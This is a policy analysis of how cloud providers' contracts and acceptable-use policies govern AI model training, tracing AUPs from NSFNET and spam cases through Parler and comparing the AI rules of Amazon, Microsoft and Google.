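# Cloud acceptable-use policies as private governance of AI model training

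## What cloud terms are and how AI developers come under them

Cloud terms are the contracts under which companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power over a network. The company is called the provider, and a customer that runs its work on the provider's machines is called a tenant. The contract usually includes an acceptable-use policy (AUP), a list of things that no tenant may do with any of the provider's services. Providers first wrote these lists to deal with spam and hijacked computers. The same lists now bind most AI developers, because most of them rent the computers on which they train their models and serve them to users.

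### What a training run needs

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The training software feeds the model a batch of data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process with the next batch. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so the developer splits the work across hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The network between the chips is almost as important as the chips themselves, because they have to exchange results at nearly every step before the next can begin, and a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. A large run lasts weeks or months. It also needs storage for the training data and for checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights that the developer saves at intervals so that, if a machine breaks, only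 hours of work are lost and not the whole run.

A developer that wanted to own the computers it trains on would have to buy the chips, find a building with enough electricity and cooling, hire people to run it, and keep the machines busy between training runs. Google and Meta own data centres on that scale, and a company that trains on its own machines has no cloud contract to obey. Most other developers rent, either from the big general providers or from GPU clouds such as CoreWeave, which specialise in AI chips.

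### Three kinds of service

A developer can rent anything from a bare machine to a finished model. With *rented compute*, the provider supplies bare or virtual machines with AI chips, and the developer installs and runs its own software. With a *managed training service*, the provider also runs the training software, and the developer brings data and code. With a *hosted model service*, the developer trains nothing from scratch and sends requests to a finished model that the provider runs.

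| Kind of service | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | EC2 | Azure virtual machines | Compute Engine |
| Managed training service | SageMaker AI | Azure Machine Learning | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
| Hosted model service | Bedrock | Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models | Gemini models on the same platform |

Google's product fits in two rows of the table. It was called Vertex AI until 22 April 2026, when the company put the new name into its terms, according to Google Cloud's log of contract changes. Developers of the largest models tend to have their own training software, so they mostly want rented compute for the main run. But the same developer may well also use a hosted model to write or filter training data, which makes it a customer in two capacities, possibly under two sets of rules.

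### The documents in the contract

The rules come in a stack of documents, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a fairly typical one.

The customer agreement is the base document, and it covers payment, liability, suspension and termination. Under the AWS agreement, last updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), customers are bound when they click "I Accept" or first use any service, whichever comes earlier. Terms accepted this way, without bargaining, are click-through terms. Customers need a valid email address and form of payment to open an account, but the agreement does not require them to declare what they intend to compute.

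The service terms then add rules for particular products. AWS's Service Terms, updated on 11 May, also require tenants to give the company accurate and complete information when they register or ask for higher usage limits (AWS, 2026). A tenant that gave a false reason for wanting more machines would already be in breach, whatever it went on to train.

The AUP is a separate document that the customer agreement incorporates by reference. CoreWeave's contract is built the same way. Under its terms, last modified on 30 June 2022, any use that violates the AUP is a breach of the contract as a whole (CoreWeave, 2022). Microsoft includes its AUP in its Product Terms, the document that sets conditions for its online services.

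Responsible-AI terms are extra rules that a provider attaches only to its AI services. In section 1.23 of the Service Terms, AWS makes tenants responsible for following its Responsible AI Policy whenever they use artificial intelligence and machine learning services "that we provide". On the natural reading, this covers SageMaker AI and Bedrock but not a bare EC2 machine on which the tenant runs its own training code. Two tenants could then train the same model on the same data under different rules if one used SageMaker AI and the other ran its own code on EC2.

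The last document, the order form, records what a customer has bought, for how long and at what price. A developer that needs a large block of chips for months will often reserve them this way. The AUP still applies to reserved chips. CoreWeave may suspend a customer's reserved machines immediately if the customer's use materially violates the terms, and may cancel the order form at the end of that month, with a partial refund.

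These documents appear to govern the trained model as well as the machines. AWS defines a tenant's content to include "any computational results" that the tenant derives from using the services. Google Cloud (2026), in Terms of Service last modified on 1 June, counts data that customers derive from their own data as customer data, and CoreWeave's definition includes everything a customer creates on its infrastructure. Model weights seem to fit all three definitions. An AWS tenant also warrants that none of its content will violate the AUP, which appears to include the weights, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a file of numbers to violate a policy about uses.

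### Which document prevails, and how the rules change

When two documents conflict, AWS gives its Service Terms priority over the Customer Agreement, and the Customer Agreement priority over the AUP. Google ranks its data-processing addendum (the privacy and security terms) first, then the order form, then the main agreement, and finally the AUP and the service-specific terms together. An exception that Google writes into a large customer's order form therefore overrides the AUP.

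The AUP's low place in the order of precedence matters only where a higher-ranking document contradicts it. If the AUP forbids something that the other documents never mention, the prohibition stands. Both companies' main agreements also require customers to comply with the AUP. The order of precedence does give AWS's responsible-AI rules an unusual position, because the duty to follow them is in the Service Terms, the highest-ranking of the three documents.

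Providers can change most of these terms on their own. AWS may change the agreement or any of its policies by posting a new version on its website. The new version takes effect when posted, and the tenant, who is responsible for checking the site, accepts it by continuing to use the services. AWS generally promises no notice before adding a prohibition to the AUP, although it promises at least 90 days' notice before it worsens a service-level agreement (its guarantee of uptime) and at least 30 days' notice before it raises a price. A few countries have exceptions. For example, Australian consumers and small businesses get 30 days' notice of changes that are materially bad for them.

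Material changes to Google's terms normally take effect 30 days after posting, but changes that concern new functions or are required by law take effect immediately. CoreWeave reserves the right to change its terms without notice. Under Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement, a click-through contract last updated in March 2019, the old agreement ends whenever a subscription renews, and the terms Microsoft has posted at that time replace it. Pay-as-you-go subscriptions renew every month, so the terms for those customers can change monthly.

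Providers use these powers regularly. Google's log lists eleven dated revisions of its service-specific terms between 29 January and 29 July 2026, many of them for new or renamed products. Some revisions matter more to AI developers, such as the one on 28 August 2023 that added a clause headed "Training Restriction". ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts, detected another change to Google's terms on 3 September, which widened the company's grounds for suspending customers over payment risk. The terms can easily change during a three-month training run.

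Large customers can avoid some of the standard terms by signing a negotiated agreement with the provider. For example, if a customer has signed an offline version of Google's terms, that version applies instead of the online terms.

### A provider's policy and a model developer's policy

In AI, "acceptable-use policy" can also mean a model developer's rules on how people may use its model, which is how Klyman uses the phrase in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Developers make these rules binding through their terms of service or the licence that comes with the model. Klyman surveyed the policies of 30 developers and found mostly lists of content that users may not generate, such as fraud, harassment and malware, along with restrictions on some activities and industries.

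A developer that trains a model on rented cloud machines must follow the cloud provider's AUP, and if it starts from another company's model, it must also follow any use policy attached to that model. For example, Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence with use restrictions. A start-up that rents EC2 machines to retrain a Llama model must comply with AWS's AUP because it is using AWS's computers, and with Meta's licence because it is using Meta's weights. If the start-up instead trained a new model from scratch on the same machines, AWS's AUP would still apply but Meta's licence would not, so the provider's policy may be the only use policy from another company that applies during training.

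Cloud terms and developers' use policies also differ in how they can be enforced. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can limit a user's requests or close the account. A developer that has published the weights can no longer do either, and Klyman counts enforceability as a major limitation of use policies, especially for open developers. A cloud provider can still switch off the machines on which someone is running or retraining those weights, but only if the machines are its own.

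Cloud terms and model developers' policies can overlap in hosted model services, where a provider offers another company's model and may pass that company's rules on to the tenant. Klyman notes that developers often distribute models through AWS, Azure and Google Cloud under custom contracts, and that it is unclear how far those contracts change the developers' published policies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also build models, so one company can write both kinds of policy.

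### Private governance

Private governance of AI training means that a company writes rules about training and enforces them itself. The rules bind developers by contract, and the provider can cut off service to a developer who breaks them without first getting a court ruling. AWS may suspend a tenant as soon as it gives notice if it "reasonably determine[s]" that the tenant is in material breach or that the tenant's use could expose AWS to liability. Suspension cuts off the tenant's access but leaves the contract in force. Google normally gives a tenant 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable-use policy before suspending the tenant.

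Suspension stops a developer's training run, and under AWS's terms the developer still owes the fees it incurs while suspended. Termination, which ends the contract, can be worse, because the developer may lose access to the only copy of its weights. AWS ordinarily gives a departing customer 30 days to retrieve its content once it has paid its bills, but does not promise this when it terminates for cause.

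AWS can also end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so it can remove a tenant that has broken no rule. It has no duty to use its powers, and under its terms, failing to enforce a provision does not waive its right to enforce it later. AWS and Google both broadly exclude rights for outsiders under their agreements, so a member of the public who feared or suffered harm from a model would generally have no contractual claim to make the provider apply its AUP. A safety law differs because a regulator can be obliged to enforce it. The cloud provider decides when to enforce its contract, which gives it many commercial reasons to do so, such as protecting its network and avoiding liability. Those reasons may or may not coincide with public safety.

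Whether these contracts govern AI training in any useful sense depends on what they forbid developers to do, how providers detect and punish violations, and whether the terms cover dangerous training. A training run is dangerous in this sense if the resulting model could add to catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm through misuse of the model or loss of control over it.

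## How cloud use policies grew out of spam and botnets

The acceptable-use policy (AUP) is older than the commercial internet. In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, paid for NSFNET, a backbone that joined regional and university networks. Those networks could use it for free if their traffic served research. A mailing-list post titled *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* quotes the draft policy in force from 1988 to mid-1990, under which traffic had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". The June 1992 version, NSFNET (1992), let companies' research arms use the network when they did open scholarly work, but under it, use for other purposes was "not acceptable".

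NSF restricted traffic to keep its subsidy for the intended purpose, not to protect anyone from harm, since an advertisement did the backbone no more damage than a physics paper. It may never have punished anyone for breaking the rules. When Bärwolff (2009), in *Enforecment of NSFNET's Acceptable Use Policy*, asked a list of internet historians whether any network had ever lost access, he noted that the project's final report didn't mention it. Later policies kept the name but reversed the default, so a cloud AUP allows everything except what it lists, whereas NSFNET's allowed only the purposes it named.

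### The first bans on bulk email

Commercial providers sold access to anyone who paid, and soon found that one customer could overload their machines. In April 1994 two immigration lawyers in Phoenix, Canter and Siegel, advertised their services for the US green card lottery in nearly 5,000 newsgroups, the discussion forums of the time. They posted through a small local provider, Internet Direct. Furious readers replied with more than 100 megabytes of email, and Internet Direct reported loads five times its previous peak. The provider's notices and user agreement survive in *Green Card Ad file (long!)*, which Burk (1994) forwarded to a mailing list.

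The agreement already banned advertising without written consent and required approval for mass mailings. It also bound users to the acceptable-use policy of any network they connected to, an early case of one network's terms being passed on to another's users. And it let the company cut off anyone whose activities it judged harmful to itself, its business relationships or other internet users. Internet Direct disabled the accounts. The lawyers threatened to sue for $250,000, arguing that they had never signed the agreement, which the company had mailed to them and they had not returned. Internet Direct said it would rewrite its contracts, and providers later closed the loophole with click-through terms.

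The advertisement annoyed people all over the world, but their replies were what hurt Internet Direct. Another administrator wrote that the lawyers had done the same thing less than three months earlier through a different provider, which had also thrown them out.

### How blocklists made spam the host's problem

Angry email was a haphazard punishment, and in the late 1990s blocklists made punishment systematic. A blocklist is a published list of internet addresses that its operator associates with spam. A mail server that subscribes to one checks the address of each incoming connection and refuses mail from any address on the list. The operator has no authority over anyone, but if enough networks subscribe, a listed address is cut off from much of the internet.

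The best-known early blocklist was the Realtime Blackhole List, run by a group called the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). Post's *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* describes how MAPS listed not only senders of spam but also networks that let strangers relay mail through their servers or that provided "spam support services". A host could therefore be listed without sending any spam.

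Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware* reported in December 2000 that MAPS had listed some 1,500 addresses belonging to Media3, a web host. Media3's contract already prohibited customers from sending unsolicited email. MAPS complained that the company would not make its customers stop advertising their websites through spam, which they could send from anywhere, though Media3 disputed this. In effect, MAPS was asking Media3 to broaden the ban in its contract. Media3 sought an injunction but failed to get one, partly because the judge thought the description "spam-friendly" appeared to be accurate (McCullagh, 2001, *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*). The two sides settled in August 2001 on confidential terms and MAPS removed the listing, according to Internet News' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001).

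Much of the pressure on hosts came from innocent customers. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of a host's customers holds which address, so listing the host's whole range is easier than picking out the offender. It also gives every other customer a reason to complain. Interland, a hosting company, had almost 100 spam sites over the years. After anti-spam groups complained about them without result, the blocklist SPEWS listed Interland's entire address range. ClickZ's *When Spam Policing Gets Out of Control* put the number of legitimate customers caught in the block at 400,000.

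A host in that position needs to remove the spammer quickly, but its own contract can delay this. Dean Anderson recalled on a network operators' mailing list that a notorious spammer had won a lawsuit against a provider, AGIS, because AGIS had not followed its own termination agreement. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests why providers would want the right to cut customers off immediately.

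### McColo

Blocklists worked less well against a host whose customers were mostly criminals. McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to the operators of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from a control server. These computers sent spam from homes and offices all over the world, so blocking mail from McColo's own addresses would not have stopped it. The blocklist operator Spamhaus wrote in *Another one bytes the dust* that it and others had been raising the alarm about McColo for several years.

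McColo itself relied on two companies, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, for its internet connection. Both withdrew their services on 11 November 2008 after seeing the evidence from a *Washington Post* investigation. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and confirmed a clear drop in spam. Before the disconnection, the provider's filters rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were sent to nonexistent addresses, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards.

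Estimates of the worldwide fall in spam vary a lot. Spamhaus saw delivery attempts drop by about 60%. The security company IronPort measured a 41% fall, from 190 billion messages a day to a rate of 112 billion, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*, and another, Marshal8e6, reported 70% in eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of it, which seems right. On 15 November a reseller reconnected McColo for a few hours, and the bots started sending spam again until Telia, the network behind the reseller, cut the link. This was accidental evidence that the shutdown had caused the fall.

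Virus Bulletin reported in *Spam levels recover* (2009) that spam had returned to its old level after four months. Spamhaus had already noticed control servers moving to hosts in Russia. Cutting off a tenant's computers can stop harmful activity within minutes, but the activity stays stopped only if other hosts also refuse the tenant.

### Spam from rented machines

Amazon's EC2 let customers rent a server for an hour, which suited spammers. By May 2008, network operators were complaining about mail from EC2 addresses. In an exchange between Atkins and Alston (2008), one wrote that, as he understood it, Amazon did not intend to act on the spam. The other wrote that Amazon told customers to send mail through an outside service. A month later, in *Intrustion attempts from Amazon EC2 IPs*, Ramasubramanian (2008) replied to a hosting company that had counted about four million connection attempts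 from EC2 against 20 of its machines in one day.

Another operator, Ian Mason, called the problem a classic externality because the victims bore the damage, while Amazon would have had to pay to prevent it. Vixie (2008), a founder of the Realtime Blackhole List, replied that he had heard this called "the chemical polluter business model".

As a remedy, the operators discussed making Amazon bear some of the cost, and some networks were already doing so. The email company Outblaze blocked EC2, and Spamhaus put EC2 addresses on a list of those that should not send mail directly. In jmason.ie's *Amazon EC2's spam and malware problems* (2008), an EC2 customer wrote that he was already planning to move his company's outgoing mail elsewhere because other networks were refusing it. Amazon told the *Washington Post* that it had a clear acceptable-use policy and moved swiftly to isolate or terminate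 offending machines whenever it received a complaint. But a customer whose machine was terminated could start another with a new address. Years later, during another wave of spam from AWS, Spamhaus reported that Amazon's abuse team sometimes had trouble identifying the accounts responsible.

### WikiLeaks and Parler

Hardly anyone defended spam, but the same kind of contract also gave Amazon power over publishers, and people disagreed sharply about what counted as harm in those cases.

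In late 2010, while WikiLeaks was publishing a collection of 250,000 classified US documents, attackers flooded its main host with traffic. WikiLeaks moved to AWS, which could absorb the attack, but Amazon removed it within days. Senator Joe Lieberman claimed responsibility for the decision, but Amazon's statement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), denied that a government inquiry had prompted the removal. WikiLeaks accused the company of lying. Amazon said it did not screen customers in advance but required them to follow its terms. Under those terms, customers had to control the rights to their content and warrant that its use "will not cause injury to any person or entity". Amazon argued that WikiLeaks did not own the documents and could not have redacted so many carefully enough to protect the people in them.

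Roberts (2010), in *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown*, thought this explanation was worse than giving in to a senator, who at least answers to voters. It is very hard to judge whether publishing a leak is dangerous enough to justify suppressing it, and Amazon had decided this alone by interpreting its own terms. A commenter objected that no customer has a right to any particular host. Roberts agreed but replied that only a couple of dozen organisations could keep a site online under such an attack, so a publisher they all refused would have no adequate host. His argument also has some force for large training runs, because few providers have enough chips to host one.

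The Parler case produced a court ruling. Parler, a lightly moderated social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, accepted AWS's customer agreement in June 2018. Clause 4.2 required it to ensure that its content, including users' posts, complied with AWS's policies. The AUP at the time prohibited activities that might be "harmful to others, our operations or reputation". AWS said in its *Opposition to Parler LLC's Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021) that it first raised violent posts with Parler on 17 November 2020 and reported more than 100 others over the next seven weeks. After Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Parler's chief executive told AWS that 26,000 reports of rule-breaking content were still awaiting review. On 9 January AWS gave notice that it would suspend the account at 11:59 the following night, and promised to preserve Parler's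 data so that Parler could move it elsewhere.

Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. In the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to make AWS restore service. Clause 7.2(b)(i) did provide for 30 days, but the next provision let AWS terminate "immediately upon notice" whenever it had the right to suspend, and section 6 let it suspend any customer in breach. Parler had not denied being in breach, so it was unlikely to win on the contract. It also had almost no evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter, and AWS did not host Twitter's main feed. The judge accepted that Parler's injuries might be irreparable, but noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of the harm. She rejected the argument that the public interest favoured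 making AWS host violent content.

The order decided only whether Parler deserved emergency relief. Free speech was not at issue, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. Parler dropped the federal suit in March and pursued Amazon in another suit, which a judge later sent back to state court, The Chronicle reported.

Parler was back online by mid-February with a smaller host, SkySilk, after at least six larger ones had reportedly turned it away, according to Competition Policy International's *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*. A cloud customer in the middle of a training run would have found a day's notice just as hard to manage.

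### Bans on cryptocurrency mining

In all these cases the provider objected to what a customer sent or published. Bans on cryptocurrency mining are different because they prohibit a type of computation. Miners use computers to compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the winner receives newly issued coins. Mining is legal in most countries, and a customer who mines on rented machines and pays the bill harms nobody.

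Cryptocurrency mining on rented machines seldom earns back the rental price, so it mainly attracts people who do not intend to pay. They sign up with stolen cards, open one free trial after another or break into other tenants' accounts. Mining turns the stolen computing time directly into money, and the provider often has to absorb the bill. In December 2022 Microsoft prohibited mining on its online services without prior written approval, citing disruption to the services and links with fraud and hijacked accounts. Google also requires written permission.

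This is a good contractual precedent for rules on training. It shows that a provider can single out a lawful computation, apply the rule to bare rented machines, and require tenants to ask permission first. A provider could use the same wording to require approval for training runs above a certain size.

The reasons for banning cryptocurrency mining apply much less well to AI training. Miners cost the provider money within a billing cycle, while AI developers are among its best customers. Mining is also suspicious almost regardless of who does it, and providers can often detect it from connections to known mining networks. A dangerous training run may use the same chips and much the same software as a harmless one, and differ only in its data or in what the finished model can do.

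### Harms that rebound on the provider

Most of these clauses protect the provider from floods of complaints, blocked addresses or unpaid bills. Even in the Parler case, Amazon executives told the court about users' threats against the company's own delivery drivers and staff, as Fortune (2021) reported. The early EC2 complaints are probably the best evidence that self-interest also drives enforcement, since operators said Amazon did little while the harm fell on others. Those operators were angry, though, and Amazon said it acted on every complaint.

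Some cases fit this pattern badly. NSF wrote its policy to protect a public purpose. Media3 suffered the punishment and went to court before it settled. Seven weeks before the Capitol riot, AWS began pressing Parler about threats to other people, although it suspended the account only after the riot, shortly after Apple and Google acted against Parler. The WikiLeaks case fits if Lieberman's account is true, but Amazon said it acted partly to protect third parties.

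Providers sometimes act on harm to outsiders, usually when the harm is already visible and someone is drawing attention to it. A dangerous model, however, might hurt people months after training ends, when the developer has already moved the weights to other machines. Providers are not put on blocklists for hosting the training run, and they would not receive many complaints in time to stop it.

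## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google forbid, service by service

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each have two sets of rules. The acceptable-use policy covers every service, including the rental of bare machines. A second, longer document covers the company's AI services and contains nearly all of its restrictions on what customers may do with AI. A developer that trains on rented compute may never be subject to the second document, so the definition of an AI service matters more than any single prohibition.

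### The lists that cover every service

The AWS acceptable use policy (AUP) of 1 July 2021 was still in force in August 2026 (AWS, 2021). Its six items forbid tenants to use any service for illegal or fraudulent activity, to violate the rights of others, to threaten or encourage "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm", to promote child sexual abuse, to attack the security of any computer or network, or to send spam. None of them mentions AI. The list is narrower in one respect than the one AWS enforced against Parler in January 2021, which banned activities that might be "harmful to others". Under the current wording, a tenant that causes serious harm without encouraging it breaks the AUP only if another item covers the harm, usually the one on illegal activity or rights.

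Most of the items depend on what the tenant uses the machines for. A gang that trains a model to break into banks is probably using EC2 to violate the security of other people's computers, but a company that trains a general programming model is not, even if a customer later uses the model to break into a bank. By then the model may be running outside AWS. When AWS decides whether a tenant has violated the AUP, it may also consider the tenant's policies and processes for preventing violations. That provision suits a website full of users' posts, but an AI developer could presumably cite its safety testing under it.

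The AUP in the *For Online Services* chapter of Microsoft's Product Terms had twelve items in August 2026. About half protect Microsoft's own products and capacity. Customers may not scrape data from a service, reverse engineer it, extract the weights of its models, bypass limits on its programming interfaces or use it "to replicate product functionality". The others cover illegal use, violations of rights, unauthorised access, spam, malware, and uses in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone. Microsoft allows these dangerous uses only on special conditions. It now bans cryptocurrency mining without the exception for written approval that it announced in 2022, and AWS has a similar ban in its Service Terms.

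Amazon's and Google's lists both have an item on violence or terrorism, but Microsoft's does not. A tenant that used an Azure virtual machine to promote violence would break the AUP only if it also broke a law or violated someone's rights.

Microsoft reworded the list for clarity on 15 June 2026, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026). The new wording applies to existing customers only when their subscriptions renew. Customers can reserve Azure capacity for up to three years, or five years for a few types of machine, and the subscription lasts as long as the reservation. A developer that reserves GPU machines for three years therefore appears to keep the same AUP throughout. AWS tenants have no such protection under the standard terms.

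Google Cloud's AUP, as posted in October 2026, contains nine prohibitions that apply to all services. It lists terrorism and violence as examples of illegal activity. It also bans distributing viruses, hoaxes and "other items of a destructive or deceptive nature". The weights of a model built to write malware might be such an item, but the clause covers only distribution, so training the model would not breach it.

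Google's AUP also has a paragraph on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It confirms that the AUP applies when customers use agents, and links to examples and recommendations. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* classify Co-Scientist, which generates and explores research proposals, as such an agent. The paragraph adds no prohibitions, and the AUP already covered every use of the services, so the paragraph's main effect is probably to stop customers from arguing that an agent's actions were not their own.

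### The policies for AI services

AWS (2025) supplements its AUP with a Responsible AI Policy, dated 13 January 2025, which contains seven prohibitions. Customers may not use AWS's AI services for intentional disinformation, to violate privacy, to depict people without their consent, to abuse minors, or "to harass, harm, or encourage the harm of individuals or specific groups". They may not deliberately circumvent safety filters. They also may not use the services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control.

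The policy also requires customers that use AI to make consequential decisions, such as diagnosing a patient or dismissing an employee, to assess the risks and put human oversight and testing in place. All customers agree to tell AWS about their intended uses on request.

Microsoft goes into far more detail in its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, dated 1 April 2025). The Code sets eight requirements for applications built on the company's AI services, including continuous testing, controls on inputs and outputs, and a channel for reporting abuse. It then sets out 21 restrictions on use and a long list of prohibited content. Many of the restrictions are very specific. For example, customers may not infer a person's emotional state from facial expressions, or use the services for facial recognition by state or local police in the United States. Another restriction is extremely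 general, banning use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society".

A separate part of the Code covers autonomous systems, which make decisions and act with little or no human intervention. Developers must give human users adequate controls to monitor these systems, detect anomalies and intervene, especially when an action is irreversible and could cause harm. This could affect training indirectly. If a developer builds an agent on a hosted Microsoft model and lets it launch training runs on rented machines, the duty would apply to the agent, even though the Code would not cover the machines.

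Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (17 December 2024), still current in September 2026, forbids four broad groups of activity: dangerous or illegal acts, attacks on the security of services, deception, and sexually explicit, violent or hateful content. The first group includes giving instructions for making illegal or regulated substances. The policy is mostly about what users get a model to generate, and it applies to Google's consumer products as well as to business customers. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm.

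### Which services count as AI services

Amazon's policy applies to "artificial intelligence and machine learning Services, features, and functionality" that AWS provides. On a natural reading, that excludes a bare EC2 machine. If a machine counted as machine-learning "functionality" because it was sold for AI training, the storage and network cables that go with it would count too.

SageMaker AI, Amazon's managed training service, is a machine-learning service in the ordinary sense, but it may not be one of the "AI Services" as AWS defines them. Section 50.1 of the Service Terms that AWS updated on 11 May 2026 lists more than 30 products under that term, and the only part of SageMaker AI on the list is an agent that helps customers customise models. A later version of the list, recorded by ConductAtlas, adds some products but still ends with that agent. AWS would hardly have needed to list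 one feature if it regarded all of SageMaker AI as an AI service.

The Responsible AI Policy uses its own term, "AI/ML Services", with a broader description instead of that list. This description probably covers a SageMaker training job, but a tenant could argue otherwise because the two definitions differ. Bedrock, the hosted model service, and Nova Forge, which customers use to build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models, are clearly covered because both are on the list.

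Microsoft's Code covers "Microsoft AI Services", which the company defines in the glossary of its Product Terms. The Azure terms online in September 2026 have a section with that heading, which deals with hosted models and ready-made tools such as speech synthesis. Azure Machine Learning, the managed training service, has a separate section, which is mainly about software licences and mentions neither the Code nor responsible use. It is therefore unclear from the Azure terms alone whether the Code governs training jobs on that service. The Code fairly clearly does not cover a virtual machine on which the tenant runs its own training code.

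On 1 June 2026 Microsoft introduced a second, confusingly similar term, "Microsoft Azure AI Services". In its change log, the company explains that certain rules should apply to all Azure services incorporating AI, and gives as examples the duty to follow technical documentation and the rules on restricted services. The Code is not among those examples, so a service could fall under the new term but not under the Code.

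The same update did extend the Code to other companies' models when customers use them through Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. Previously, the Code had covered only Microsoft's own AI services and the models that Microsoft sold directly, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. In July, August and November, Microsoft went on to adjust the clause that makes the Code binding, describing each change as a clarification.

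Google's Prohibited Use Policy applies to "interactions with generative AI" in products that refer to the policy. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page links the policy to the company's "Generative AI Services", where Google uses automated classifiers to detect violations. A Compute Engine machine is not a generative AI service in any normal sense, and Google Cloud's product menu lists rented GPUs under "Compute", separately from the AI products.

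The policy is harder to apply to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which offers both managed training and hosted models. A customer that sends prompts to Gemini there is interacting with generative AI, but one that trains a new model from random weights has no finished model to interact with, at least until training has made some progress. The policy seems a poor fit for such training, but neither the policy nor the monitoring page excludes it.

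So none of the three AI policies appears to cover training on rented machines, and only Amazon's is likely to cover training from scratch on a managed service. This makes some sense for the providers, because people will blame them for harmful text or images from a model they run in a hosted service. But the largest training runs mostly use rented compute, so the runs most likely to produce a dangerous model come under the AUPs alone.

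### The same model under three sets of rules

Suppose a start-up is building a model to pick out vehicles in drone footage, and its main customer is an army. It first trains the model with its own code on rented GPU machines. It then repeats the training on a managed service with the same data and gets much the same weights. Finally, it abandons its own model and fine-tunes a hosted one on the footage. The documents in the table bind the start-up at each step.

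| Step | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPU machines | Customer Agreement, general Service Terms, AUP | Customer agreement, Product Terms including the AUP and general Azure terms | Terms of Service, general service-specific terms, AUP |
| Managed training service | All of the above; probably the Responsible AI Policy | All of the above; Azure Machine Learning terms and Nvidia's licence; the Code is uncertain | All of the above; the Prohibited Use Policy is doubtful |
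| Adapting a hosted model | All of the above; Responsible AI Policy, AI Services terms, sometimes the model seller's licence | General terms and AUP; the Code, generative AI terms, terms for the particular model | Terms of Service, service-specific terms and AUP; Prohibited Use Policy |

No provider's AUP has a weapons rule that would apply to the start-up's use of rented machines. Google has one only for its Maps Platform, where customers may not assist in the use of weapons if that use is likely to be unlawful. That rule could apply to the start-up if it planned drone routes with Google Maps, but not if it only trained the drone's vision model on Google's GPUs.

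If the start-up uses Amazon's managed service, it probably comes under the Responsible AI Policy and its weapons clause. But training a model to recognise vehicles does not *perform* a lethal function, and if the army later runs the model on computers inside its drones, it isn't using an AWS service when it fires. The clause would apply most clearly to a weapon that sent its images to an AWS service and fired automatically based on the result, but most people would not build one that way.

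The duty to disclose intended uses would probably matter more, because AWS could ask the start-up what the model was for and the start-up would have to answer.

AWS can also ask some questions about rented machines. Section 1.3 of its Service Terms requires every tenant to provide information "related to Your Content" that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance, and a tenant's content seems to include its model weights. This gives AWS real power over a training run on bare machines, but AWS may use it only to check whether the tenant is following the agreement, and there isn't much to check because the AUP has only six items.

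When the start-up adapts a hosted model, it may also have to follow the model developer's rules. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* page collects the licences of outside sellers, and customers accept a seller's terms by using its model. Under Microsoft's *model specific terms*, a customer that chooses xAI's Grok must follow xAI's own acceptable-use policy, which xAI has the right to enforce. The start-up also comes under Microsoft's Code at this stage. The Code never mentions weapons, but its ban on use that can harm individuals, read literally, would cover almost any weapon.

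The footage and the customer are the same at every step, and only the amount of work the provider does for the start-up changes. If the start-up disliked the rules for managed services, it could go back to renting machines from the same provider, with some extra engineering. A large developer could easily handle that extra work.

### How the policies compare

The next table lists each document's rules on five subjects. "None" means the document has no rule on that subject, though a more general clause could still apply.

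| Document | Forbidden harms | Weapons | Human oversight | Intended use on request | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AUP | Illegal acts, violations of rights, encouraging serious harm, child abuse, attacks on computers, spam | None | None | None | None |
| AWS Responsible AI Policy | Disinformation, privacy violations, impersonation, abuse of minors, harm to individuals or specific groups, evading safety filters | No lethal function without human authorisation or control | Required for consequential decisions | Yes | None |
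| Microsoft AUP | Illegal acts, violations of rights, unauthorised access, spam, malware, some safety-critical uses | None | None | None | None |
| Microsoft Code of Conduct | Any use that can harm individuals, organisations or society, plus many specific harms | None | Required for all applications, with more for autonomous systems | None | Exception for safety work; consent rules for voice models |
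| Google Cloud AUP | Illegal acts, violations of rights, terrorism and violence, destructive or deceptive items, spam | Maps Platform only | None | None | None |
| Google Prohibited Use Policy | Dangerous or illegal acts, security attacks, violent or hateful content, deception | None | Required for automated decisions in high-risk fields | None | None |

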